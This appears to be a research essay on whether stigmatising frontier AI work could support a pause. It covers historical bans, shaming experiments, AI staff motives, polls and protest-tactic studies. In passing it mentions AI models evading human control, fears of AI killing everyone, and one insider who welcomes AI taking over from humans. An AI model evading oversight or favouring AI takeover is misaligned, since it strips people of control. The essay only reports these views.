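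Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that the governments leaving the treaty mainly wanted to look determined, and that the mines may harm their own citizens more than an invader. But these governments plainly did not expect stigma to hurt them much. The remaining members expressed "regret", and Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that 162 countries are still in the treaty, so the ban has not collapsed. It has failed mainly in countries with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty, and opponents of a pause expect the United States to behave like those countries if China keeps building frontier AI.

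### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within weeks President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning, and dozens of countries later made it illegal to clone a baby. A sect claimed in 2002 that one had been born, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a baby.

This looks like the success Miller describes, but cloning a baby was also dangerous and of little use. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and couples who wanted children had other fertility treatments. The stigma covered only one use of the technology, and scientists kept using similar methods to clone animals and make human stem cells. Very few people stood to lose money by respecting the stigma.

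In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Researchers around the world condemned him, including more than a hundred in China who called such experiments crazy. His university dismissed him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

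No one has credibly reported another such birth. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but his country's health ministry called the idea premature. This restraint may not last. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos, but the ban will get harder to maintain as editing becomes safer or more useful.

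### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Supporters of a pause have studied Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) crops as a possible model. Without needing a disaster, campaigners there stopped a technology from which powerful companies expected large profits.

Companies began selling GM crops in the early 1990s, when few Europeans had thought about them. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American GM soya reached Europe the same year, and news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, followed. Moyer, whose scheme PauseAI uses to describe its own role, called shocking incidents that reveal a problem to the public "trigger events". Mad cow disease and Dolly had no logical connection to the safety of GM food, but they made people suspicious of tampering with nature and of officials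 who told them not to worry.

Newspapers called genetically modified food "Frankenfoods", and their hostile tone probably mattered more than the amount of coverage. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The protests were often tiny. Activists dressed as superheroes invaded a Monsanto office, and others took off their clothes at the World Food Summit.

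Green parties, which were in government in several countries, including Germany and France, supported the campaigners, as did consumer groups, churches and many farmers. Several governments began banning GM crops in 1997, even though the European Union had approved them. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals, and the EU authorised no new GM crop until 2004.

Retailers helped the trend against GM food but did not start it. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets at supermarkets, and in March 1998 the British chain Iceland announced that it was removing GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Most other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Dropping GM ingredients was an easy concession because shoppers gained almost nothing from them and suppliers could find ordinary soya and maize. Politicians also learned from it that a ban would not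 annoy voters.

Some activists went further and destroyed crops in the field, often secretly. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the new rules and the lack of customers also discouraged researchers. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000.

Europe's restraint on GM crops has lasted for a generation. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of them, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. But European livestock ate imported GM soya, and patients used insulin made by GM bacteria. People objected to growing GM crops and to eating them directly, but tolerated the technology where it was useful or out of sight. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

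### Why other continents kept planting

American regulators had decided by 1992 to treat most GM food like any other food, and farmers were planting GM crops widely before opponents could organise. Americans had not recently experienced a food scandal like mad cow disease either. Campaigners in Europe could lobby more than a dozen national governments and needed only a few sympathetic ones to stall approvals, while those in the United States had to persuade federal agencies. The political scientist Christine Mahoney compared lobbying in both places and found that companies and citizens' groups each succeeded roughly 60% of the time in Europe. In the United States, companies succeeded 89% of the time and citizens' groups 40%.

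Brazil's experience with GM soya shows that a ban can fail when farmers can get profitable seed from a neighbouring country. Brazilian courts blocked the crop in 1998, but farmers smuggled in seed from Argentina and planted it. The government gave them temporary permission in 2003 and legalised the crop permanently in 2005. Europe's stigma against GM crops did spread to some countries, partly through trade. Zambia refused GM food aid during a severe food shortage in 2002, partly because of safety fears and partly because its farmers might lose European customers.

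Most scientists who have examined the evidence think the GM crops on sale are as safe to eat as ordinary ones. The campaign against them therefore shows that people can stigmatise a technology whether or not it is dangerous. This may encourage pause supporters, but it should also worry them, because a stigma on AI could just as easily fall on harmless research.

An American pause could not follow the European route exactly. If a single state banned frontier training, developers might just move to another state, so campaigners would need the federal government to act. In 2023 they had almost no allies in Washington who wanted a pause, but Senator Sanders now proposes one. The opposition is also much richer. Monsanto was worth about $25 billion in the late 1990s ($47 billion in 2023 money), while Anthropic alone is worth more than a trillion. Many people also enjoy using AI, unlike early GM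 food.

### Shaming governments over human rights

Human rights groups often condemn people they cannot force to stop. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton examined 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. After the United Nations, activists or the press condemned them, governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections. But many continued to kill and torture their opponents, and some did so more than before. Hafner-Burton thought some leaders could not control their security forces, while others used terror to offset the reforms they had just made.

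Matthew Krain reached a more hopeful conclusion in *J'accuse!* (2012). He studied only genocides and politicides (mass killings of political groups) between 1976 and 2008, and found that condemnation tended to make them less severe.

Krain and Hafner-Burton asked different questions. Krain's measure would count it as progress if a government committing mass murder responded to criticism by killing fewer people, even if it remained among the worst in the world. Hafner-Burton included governments with milder records, which had more room to get worse or to switch from one abuse to another. Critics also tend to speak up when abuses are rising or at their peak. Shaming can then look harmful because abuses were already rising, or effective because they would have fallen anyway. Both researchers tried to correct for such problems statistically, but neither could randomly assign which governments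 were shamed.

The effect of shaming also depends on who does it. Jack Snyder argues that people often experience criticism from outsiders as an insult to their whole group, so they rally behind a leader who defies it. Rochelle Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), finds that governments criticise their rivals most readily but have more influence over their friends, who value the relationship. A leader can easily dismiss a rival's complaint as an attack on the nation, and may become more popular by ignoring it.

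Shaming AI companies could have similar effects, although companies are not nations. American campaigners who shamed Chinese developers might make them national heroes. Terman's findings also suggest that an engineer who still wants a former colleague's respect will take that colleague's criticism more seriously than criticism from a stranger outside the office.

### How frontier AI compares

The table compares the conditions that made restraint easier or harder. The judgements are rough. For example, a threatened country might value landmines much more than a peaceful one.

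| Case | Value of breaking the restraint | Ease of detection | Substitute | Visible victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Usually modest | Use is fairly easy to detect, production harder | Other weapons | Many |
| Nuclear first use | Potentially high, but with a risk of retaliation | Immediate | Conventional weapons | Many |
| Landmines | Modest, but higher on a threatened border | Often only after someone finds or steps on one | Other defences | Many, mostly civilians |
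| Cloned babies | Low | Hard before a birth | Fertility treatment | None confirmed |
| Edited babies | Low so far | Hard before a birth | Embryo screening | Three children, with unknown effects |
| GM crops in Europe | Some for farmers, little for shoppers | Easy with a laboratory test | Ordinary crops | None confirmed |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Easier for huge data centres than for small training runs | Existing models and specialised AI | Some from existing AI, none from superintelligence |

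The biggest difference between frontier AI and stigmatised weapons is AI's greater commercial and military value. Pornography is stigmatised but remains a large industry because people will pay for it. Miller thinks this comparison is misleading, since a few people with a camera can make pornography but not a frontier model. This is a fair objection, but developers who need so much capital also have rich backers, and governments that want the technology for defence can protect them from public disapproval.

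Frontier AI development is easier to detect than a cloned embryo, at least while the best models need enormous data centres. But it is harder to inspect for than chemical weapons, because inspectors under the 1993 chemical weapons treaty know which substances to look for, and the formula for mustard gas is fixed, while AI training methods improve every year.

Existing models would stay in use during a pause, so campaigners can offer them as a decent substitute for new ones. That would satisfy many customers, but probably not a government that expects its rival to build something better.

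The main thing AI campaigners lack is victims. Landmine survivors could show diplomats what the weapon had done to them. People who have lost work to AI can also speak about it, but superintelligence does not exist, so it has no victims. The campaign against GM food managed without confirmed victims, although people could easily imagine being harmed by what they ate.

### Did anyone target the researchers?

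Knight objected that few successful campaigns had targeted individual researchers, and the nuclear case mostly supports this. The movement that Tannenwald describes condemned the bomb and the governments that might use it. Critics did condemn some weapons scientists, who found various ways to cope, but other atomic scientists were early allies. In June 1945 a group of them wrote the Franck report, which argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They hoped that public disapproval might eventually keep it out of war, as with poison gas. Condemning every physicist would have made it harder for the movement to use those warnings.

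He Jiankui is the clearest exception. His colleagues condemned him by name, he lost his job, and other scientists could see that the same might happen to them. But he had also broken rules that his profession already accepted, and he went to prison, so nobody can tell how much of other scientists' later restraint came from shame and how much from fear of prosecution. Stigma did not keep him out of research, as he set up a new laboratory after his release in 2022.

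AI developers, by contrast, have not agreed that building more capable models is wrong, and thousands of them do it openly and legally. If researchers first agreed on a rule, such as never training a model above a certain limit without outside inspection, they could ostracise anyone who broke it, much as geneticists ostracised He.

As a closer precedent, Miller cites hostility to research on intelligence, sex differences and the genetics of behaviour, which he says deterred students, cut off government funding and kept work out of leading journals. That campaign targeted researchers and probably slowed some of their work. But the genetics of behaviour still grew once reading DNA became cheap, and by 2022 one study of genes and education included about 3 million people.

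## Whether people who are shamed leave, reform or resist

AI engineers whom campaigners condemn can quit, stay and behave differently, or decide that the campaigners are wrong. No experiment has tested which they choose. But researchers have threatened to reveal the behaviour of students, voters and tax debtors to people they know, and measured whether the threat changed that behaviour.

### Exposure to classmates and neighbours

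Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues (2011), in *Shame and honour drive cooperation*, put 180 first-year students at the University of British Columbia into groups of six classmates. Each student started with 12 Canadian dollars and in each of 12 rounds secretly chose whether to put a dollar into a common pool, which everyone shared equally. The group did best if everyone gave, but each student did best by keeping their money. In some groups, students knew that after round ten the two who had given least would have to write their names on a board under the words "I donated least". Those groups gave an average of $33.80 in the first ten rounds, out of a possible $60. Groups whose members stayed anonymous gave $22.10, so the threat of shame raised giving by 53%.

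Giving fell once the threat of being named was over. In the last round, the students who had been named gave an average of 15 cents, while the anonymous members of their groups gave 34. There is no sign that shame reformed them, though this does not prove that it made them give less, since they had been the least generous all along and had nothing left to fear. Honour worked almost as well as shame. Groups that expected their two most generous members to be named gave $32.60, and those two kept giving more than the shamed students afterwards. Campaigners might therefore achieve something similar by celebrating engineers who leave.

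Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested exposure on a much larger scale. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they sent about 80,000 households one of four letters and sent nothing to another 100,000.

| What the letter contained | Turnout |
|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% |
| A reminder that voting is a civic duty | 31.5% |
| The reminder, and a notice that researchers would check who voted | 32.2% |
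| The reminder, and the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| The reminder, and the voting records of the household and its neighbours | 37.8% |

The last letter also warned that an updated list would follow after the election. It raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, at $1.93 per extra vote, compared with about $20 for door-to-door canvassing. According to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, households that received it were still more likely to vote in another primary two years later, though not in that year's presidential election. But about 62% of its recipients did not vote, and many recipients phoned the senders demanding to be left alone.

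Tax debtors were harder to influence. In *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015) wrote to 34,334 people in Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin who together owed half a billion dollars and whose states had already published their names online. They told some debtors that nobody else in their area would hear about the list, and others that their neighbours would. Among the quarter with the smallest debts, up to about $2,300, the extra exposure raised the share who paid within ten weeks by 2.1 percentage points, a large effect given that only about one debtor in ten paid at all. Among people who owed more, exposure made no measurable difference. A reminder of the financial penalties raised payment by only 0.7 points, but it worked for debts of every size.

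Perez-Truglia and Troiano conclude that there is a limit to what people will pay to protect their reputation with the neighbours. Their experiment may understate the effect of shame, because many of these debtors had ignored the tax office for years, and anyone who had paid early to stay off the list was not in the sample. Nearly all the small debts must have come from Kentucky, since the other two states listed only people who owed at least $2,500 or $5,000. Differences between the states could therefore explain some of the difference between large and small debts.

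### When complying is cheap

Most people in these experiments probably accepted the rule they were breaking. Gerber and colleagues found that pressure had about the same effect on regular voters as on people who rarely voted, and suggest this is because nearly everyone agrees that citizens ought to vote. Complying also took little money or effort, whether it meant giving up a dollar a round, going to the polling station or, for the debtors who responded, making a fairly small payment.

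An engineer who leaves an AI company may give up several hundred thousand dollars a year, and most colleagues see nothing wrong with the job. If the experiments are a good guide, shame is more likely to lead that engineer to sign a statement or object at work than to resign.

Pressure can also provoke people into doing the opposite of what they are told. Gerber and colleagues mention earlier research in which people littered more when told "don't litter" than when told nothing, and more still when told "don't you dare litter".

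### Shaming with a way back

The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in his 1989 book *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* that the effect of shaming depends on how people do it. In reintegrative shaming, people condemn the act but continue to respect the offender, whom they forgive once the offender has made amends. In stigmatising shaming, they treat the whole person as bad and offer no way back. Braithwaite expected the first to reduce crime and the second to increase it. PauseAI similarly endorses criticism of harmful actions but not of character.

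Researchers revised the theory in 2001 after finding that the same encounter could both stigmatise offenders and reintegrate them. *From reintegrative shaming to restorative institutional hybridity* (Forsyth and Braithwaite, 2020) gives three conditions for a good result: the offender must respect the people who disapprove, agree that the act was harmful, and feel on balance that others still want them back. These conditions, like Terman's findings about governments, suggest that criticism works better from a former colleague than from a stranger.

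Police in Canberra, Australia, took part in four randomised experiments on this idea in the 1990s. Tyler, Sherman and colleagues followed 900 drink-driving cases in *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism* (2007). Some drivers went to court, where they were usually fined, temporarily banned from driving and named in the local newspaper. Others went to a conference with five friends or relatives, who were supposed to condemn the drink-driving but support the driver. These drivers agreed to make amends, for example by giving to charity, and avoided a criminal record.

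Drivers who went to a conference were no less likely to reoffend over the next four years. But in both groups, drivers who felt that their procedure was fair and reintegrative had more respect for the law afterwards and reoffended less. This is weaker evidence for Braithwaite's theory than a difference between the groups would have been, because drivers who already meant to obey the law may have been more inclined to feel respected.

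*Reintegrative shaming of violence, drink-driving and property crime* reports that violent young offenders who attended a conference committed 38 fewer offences a year per 100 offenders than those who went to court. The other three experiments showed no such gain, and drink-drivers who attended a conference did slightly worse at first. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix* says the drink-drivers may have done worse because only the courts took away people's licences.

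Surveys support Braithwaite's theory more than the experiments do. Murphy and Harris (2007), in *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, surveyed 652 Australian tax offenders and found that those who felt reintegrated were less likely to report evading tax again. This may be the closest comparison with well-paid professionals, though it relies on offenders' own reports of their conduct. Tosouni (2008) found only partial support among 249 young offenders. Feeling fairly treated and feeling ashamed of the offence were each associated with weaker intentions to reoffend. Braithwaite calls the evidence very encouraging, which is generous given that three of the four Canberra experiments showed no benefit.

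### Shame, guilt and blame

Psychologists often distinguish guilt, feeling bad about something one did, from shame, feeling bad about who one is. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez assessed 476 jail inmates soon after they arrived and followed most of them for a year after release. In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), they report that inmates prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Inmates prone to shame were more likely to reoffend if they blamed other people for their troubles, and less likely if they did not.

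Tangney and her colleagues think guilt is useful because it makes people want to confess, apologise or repair the damage, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*. This supports TsviBT's advice to condemn actions rather than character. However, the researchers measured people's general tendency to feel shame, not the effects of being shamed by someone. *When style meets strategy* adds that guilt and shame overlap and that their effects depend on the context, so campaigners cannot count on producing only guilt.

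Some engineers will respond by blaming their accusers. Barak's anger at the Nazi comparison is not clear evidence of this, because he had good reason to object.

### How workers defend a tainted job

Workers in disreputable jobs can also turn to each other for support. In *How Can You Do It?* (1999), the management researchers Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner used earlier studies of what sociologists call dirty work, such as collecting rubbish or exotic dancing, to argue that outsiders' contempt tends to strengthen a group's culture. Members find a nobler purpose in the work, give more weight to its better parts, and focus on rewards unrelated to the stigma. They also dismiss critics as ignorant and compare themselves with people whose jobs look worse.

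AI staff can easily do all of this. They can say that they are curing diseases or keeping a less careful company from winning, and point to a rival with weaker safeguards. But Ashforth and Kreiner were proposing a theory based mainly on people who had stayed in their jobs, so it does not show how many others left or never applied.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found similar defences at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. Gusterson had campaigned against those weapons before he began his fieldwork there in the 1980s. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he describes scientists with varied political and religious beliefs who had thought about the ethics of their jobs and mostly decided that their bombs helped prevent war. Secrecy stopped them from discussing much of their work at home, which made colleagues more important to them. Taking part in a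 nuclear test helped turn a newcomer into a full member of the group.

In June 1982 police arrested more than a thousand protesters who were blockading these scientists' laboratory. The laboratory went on designing weapons, and the United States did not stop testing them until Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992. The protests did not make the scientists leave en masse, though they may have discouraged some graduates from joining and may have helped bring about the moratorium by changing voters' minds.

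### Who accepts immoral work, and for what pay

A bad reputation appears to deter recruits. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) cites a report that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, and notes that tobacco companies have warned shareholders about recruitment. If fewer people are willing to do a job, the employer has to pay more for it.

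To test this, they asked people in Switzerland to rate the morality of various industries and compared the ratings with wages. Tobacco wholesalers, arms manufacturers and lenders were rated poorly. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral, roughly a typical distance from the average, paid about 7 to 15% more. The researchers allowed for differences in workers' age, experience and responsibilities, but these industries may also pay well for reasons unrelated to morality.

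They then set up a labour market in a laboratory, where they could change only the morality of a job. The 240 participants first played a dice game in which they could lie for money at a possible cost to a children's charity. Just over a quarter lied for gain. The participants then competed for paid work advising a stranger. In some markets the advice was harmless. In others, they had to recommend an option that would lose the stranger money and deprive the charity of a malaria treatment, while claiming that it would save the most children. The dishonest job paid nearly twice as much as the harmless one, a difference of about 2.6 Swiss francs per round, and the gap did not shrink over 15 rounds.

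The second experiment, with 354 participants, is closer to the dilemma of an engineer who worries about AI. The harmful job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Simulated workers filled any job that participants refused, so refusing prevented no harm. Anyone who took the job could pay 0.20 francs to reduce the transfer. A person who cared only about the outcome should therefore have wanted the job, to do it less harmfully.

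Many honest participants avoided it anyway. The table shows how often each group did the jobs on offer.

| Job | Honest in the dice game | Lied for gain |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: harmful advice | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| First experiment: harmless advice | 82.7% | 82.5% |
| Second experiment: helping the gun lobby | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Second experiment: helping the gun-safety group | 59.4% | 64.1% |
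| Second experiment: a task with no consequences | 59.0% | 66.5% |

The harmful jobs went disproportionately to people who had lied, while the smaller gaps for the other jobs could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence for the worry behind the selection model, that stigma leaves less scrupulous people in the job. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, honest workers also paid to improve the outcome more often, 40% of the time compared with 16% for those who had lied.

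Surprisingly, workers in the harmful job paid to reduce the damage 34% of the time, while workers in the beneficial job paid to do extra good only 17% of the time. Schneider and colleagues found that higher wages might explain part of this difference, and suggest that some people wanted to make up for having taken a dirty job. An AI company with many uneasy staff might likewise put more effort into safety. But the experiment does not show that stigma makes anyone more careful, because it compared a harmful job with a beneficial one, not with the same harmful job in a society that approved of it.

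The participants were also choosing whether to take a job for a few francs, and most agreed that the job was immoral. They had no career, shares or colleagues to lose. The results therefore apply more directly to AI recruits than to current staff, and among recruits, only to those who already have doubts about the work.

### What AI staff believe and want

The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent many hours interviewing researchers at frontier AI companies off the record. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, she said the people she knows in the industry overwhelmingly expect mass job losses within a few years. When she asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, most had no idea. Some researchers also think AI might kill everyone. They keep building it, some because they expect it to do humanity a great deal of good, some because they think it is coming whatever they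 do, and some because they want to be rich enough to escape a "permanent underclass" of people whom AI has made unemployable.

A small minority do not mind if AI takes over from people. One person in the field told Sun he worried about "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", meaning humans. Sun does not think this view is common inside the companies. Some of her subjects were friends or acquaintances, so her interviews are better evidence that these motives exist than of how common each is.

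We can reasonably infer that these groups would react differently to stigma. People who expect AI to do great good can believe, as the Livermore scientists did, that they are doing necessary work that outsiders misunderstand. Those who want financial security would need a comparable income elsewhere. The few who would welcome a world run by AI have already rejected the campaigners' most basic assumption. Staff who think AI is inevitable may be easier to persuade than they sound, since many of the honest participants in the gun experiment refused harmful work even though somebody else was certain to do it.

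High pay makes leaving harder. Sun takes the industry's salaries as a sign that talent is scarce, and Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Scarcity can explain such offers, so they are not evidence that companies are already paying people to put up with stigma. If the Swiss premium of 7 to 15% applied to an engineer earning $900,000, it would add roughly $65,000 to $135,000 a year, which the largest companies could easily pay. But Swiss wages are a poor guide to salaries this large, and a stronger stigma would require a larger premium.

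Social circles may matter more than pay. Sun describes the AI community as very insular and points out that most of the public don't know anyone who works at an AI company. Miller's plan to have friends and relatives show disapproval would therefore depend on fairly few people, many of whom work in the industry themselves.

These circles also stigmatise caution. Sun says that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley for anyone who wants to slow AI down, while founders win admiration for promising to automate all human labour. She worries that this discourages impressionable young people from choosing safety over capabilities work, though technical safety research has suffered less because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed its concerns. Stigmatising capabilities work might help counter that pressure, especially if the disapproval came from people young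 engineers admire. But if campaigners also condemned the companies' safety staff, a cautious graduate who took such a job could face contempt from both sides.

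## Whether harsh tactics win or lose the public

Miller thinks most people already oppose the race to superintelligence and only need to find out how many others agree. Knight fears that calling developers evil would drive those people away. Polls can test part of Miller's claim, and experiments on climate and animal rights protests are relevant to Knight's concern.

### What people say about slowing AI

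Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center interviewed a representative sample of 2,140 adults, and 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Only 8% of adults thought development was too slow. A Pew Research Center survey seven months earlier put the share who said "too fast" at 63% (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

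Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. The extra opinions seem to have been "about right" and "too slow", which suggests that undecided people do not lean towards slowing down.

Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that, of 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025, 67% supported and 16% opposed temporarily pausing work on AI that can outperform people at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. The wording probably raised support, because it attributed the proposal to "some experts" and included no argument against it. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe, though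 the institute campaigns for restraint and is PauseAI's largest funder. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both policies.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, put several versions of the choice to 1,007 likely voters to test how much the alternative offered affects their answers. The voters came from online panels that anyone can join, so they may represent the country less well than AP-NORC's sample. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording, which is shortened here.

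| Question | For the restriction | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it (agree or disagree) | 82% | 8% |
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries (support or oppose) | 55% | 26% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |

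In a poll reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred guardrails to the same ban by 45. *The AI Safety Majority* concludes that voters who chose the ban were mostly rejecting unregulated AI. That seems right, but the guardrails question favoured guardrails by telling voters that models would have to include protections against evading human control. Preventing such evasion is the main purpose of a ban, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it.

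The 82% result is the most encouraging for PauseAI, because the statement is close to its demand. But voters only had to agree or disagree, they heard no objection, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from September 2026, sums up the public as wanting to slow AI but not stop it. In Britain too, most of the 2,774 adults surveyed for *UK Compass* wanted more active regulation.

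American voters still favour caution when poll questions mention China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries such as China. A narrower majority supported international standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll, even though the question warned that China might carry on without restrictions. Neither poll question asked people to accept a complete American stop while China kept going, which is what opponents of a pause worry about most.

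Support for a ban also predates most of the campaign for one. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 62.9% of Americans in one 2023 survey supported banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. PauseAI was founded only that year. Campaigners therefore did not have to create this support, though they may have sustained it.

### Agreement and priority

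Politicians also want to know whether voters care enough to act. In a Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters in May 2026, 40% called AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

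Those numbers are high, but respondents could call any number of goals important. About 8 in 10 also wanted the government to protect workers, and about half wanted it to promote innovation. At least 3 in 10 must therefore have given high priority to both human control and innovation, and a pause might force them to choose. The answers also don't show whether anyone would change their vote.

Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Data centres had nonetheless become a prominent issue in several major races before the November 2026 midterms. Unlike people campaigning for a treaty on superintelligence, people campaigning against a data centre have a particular building to oppose and a local official to complain to.

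*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of catastrophe have not clearly increased public interest in regulating AI. It suggests that campaigners should talk more about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This could bring in more people, but they, like the movement's other allies, might settle for much less than a pause.

### Whether people know that others agree

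Miller's argument about the silent majority also requires people to underestimate how many others share their view. Researchers can test this by asking people for their own opinion and for a guess about everyone else's. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber did this for climate policy in a 2022 study of about 6,000 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported the main policies, but people guessed that only 37% to 43% did.

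A similar gap could exist for AI, but the AI polls above measured only people's own opinions. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that the gap runs the other way, with a loud minority attacking AI online while most people quietly use it. It cites evidence that a small group writes most posts on platforms such as Twitter, and that 55% of people across 26 countries see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. This does not contradict the polls, because a person can like ChatGPT and still want its makers to slow down.

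Even if Miller is right that people misjudge what their neighbours think, correcting them might not help him much. If the AI Policy Institute's figures are accurate, they would learn that a large majority supports guardrails and a small minority would prefer a ban.

### Protests that put people off

*The activist's dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how people react to extreme protest, meaning protest that seems harmful, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants read about movements, including ones for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump, whose supporters did things like block highways or vandalise property.

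In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five, they also became less supportive of its central cause, largely regardless of their politics or their prior views on the issue. The researchers traced this to weaker social identification, the feeling that the protesters are people like oneself. Observers judged the extreme actions immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and then supported the movement less.

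The dilemma in the title is that tactics that reduce popular support also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. An earlier version, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, found that activists were willing to use such tactics because they expected them to win people over. It also counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, which makes it more relevant to calling engineers evil. But the experiments mostly tested what protesters did, and people might forgive harsh words more easily than a blocked road.

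*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger French experiment with even more discouraging results. In a representative sample of 8,001 people, some saw no protest, while others saw a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with people who saw no protest, those who saw extreme tactics were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax for fossil fuel companies. Support fell further as the tactics became more extreme.

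Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian students and the other of 511 people in Britain. Participants thought worse of activists who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint, but showed no sign of becoming less supportive of climate action. With samples this small, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

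### When radicals help moderates

Elmore expects radicals to make moderates look more reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this positive radical flank effect in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group whose goals and tactics the researchers varied. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group in the same movement.

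In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, which included blocking traffic, throwing blood over meat lorries and sometimes advocating violence. These tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, which used a different scale, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation.

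Demanding an end to all meat-eating reduced support for the animal rights group about twice as much as violent and disruptive tactics did. It also hardly changed support for the moderates, whereas those tactics had increased it. If AI is similar, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban will not make a pause seem moderate by comparison. Its members' willingness to break the law might make PauseAI seem more reasonable, while making Stop AI less popular.

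Simpson and colleagues note that their design favours a positive result, because participants compared the two groups within minutes. In real life, people may remember only that some activists were violent. The effect could also weaken or reverse if opponents convince the public that the groups are the same, which is a particular danger for this movement. After the attack on Altman's home, the Fortune reporter Goldman introduced PauseAI and Stop AI to readers as "two anti-AI groups with similar names", and PauseAI and PauseAI US are even harder to tell apart. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more if they openly reject the radicals, so PauseAI's break with the American leadership could have improved its public standing if people noticed it.

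Later experiments give mixed support. The French researchers looked for a radical flank effect in a sample nearly three times as large and found none. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, had people read fictional newspaper articles about protests over university catering in Britain and fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British case but only reduced support for the radicals in the American one.

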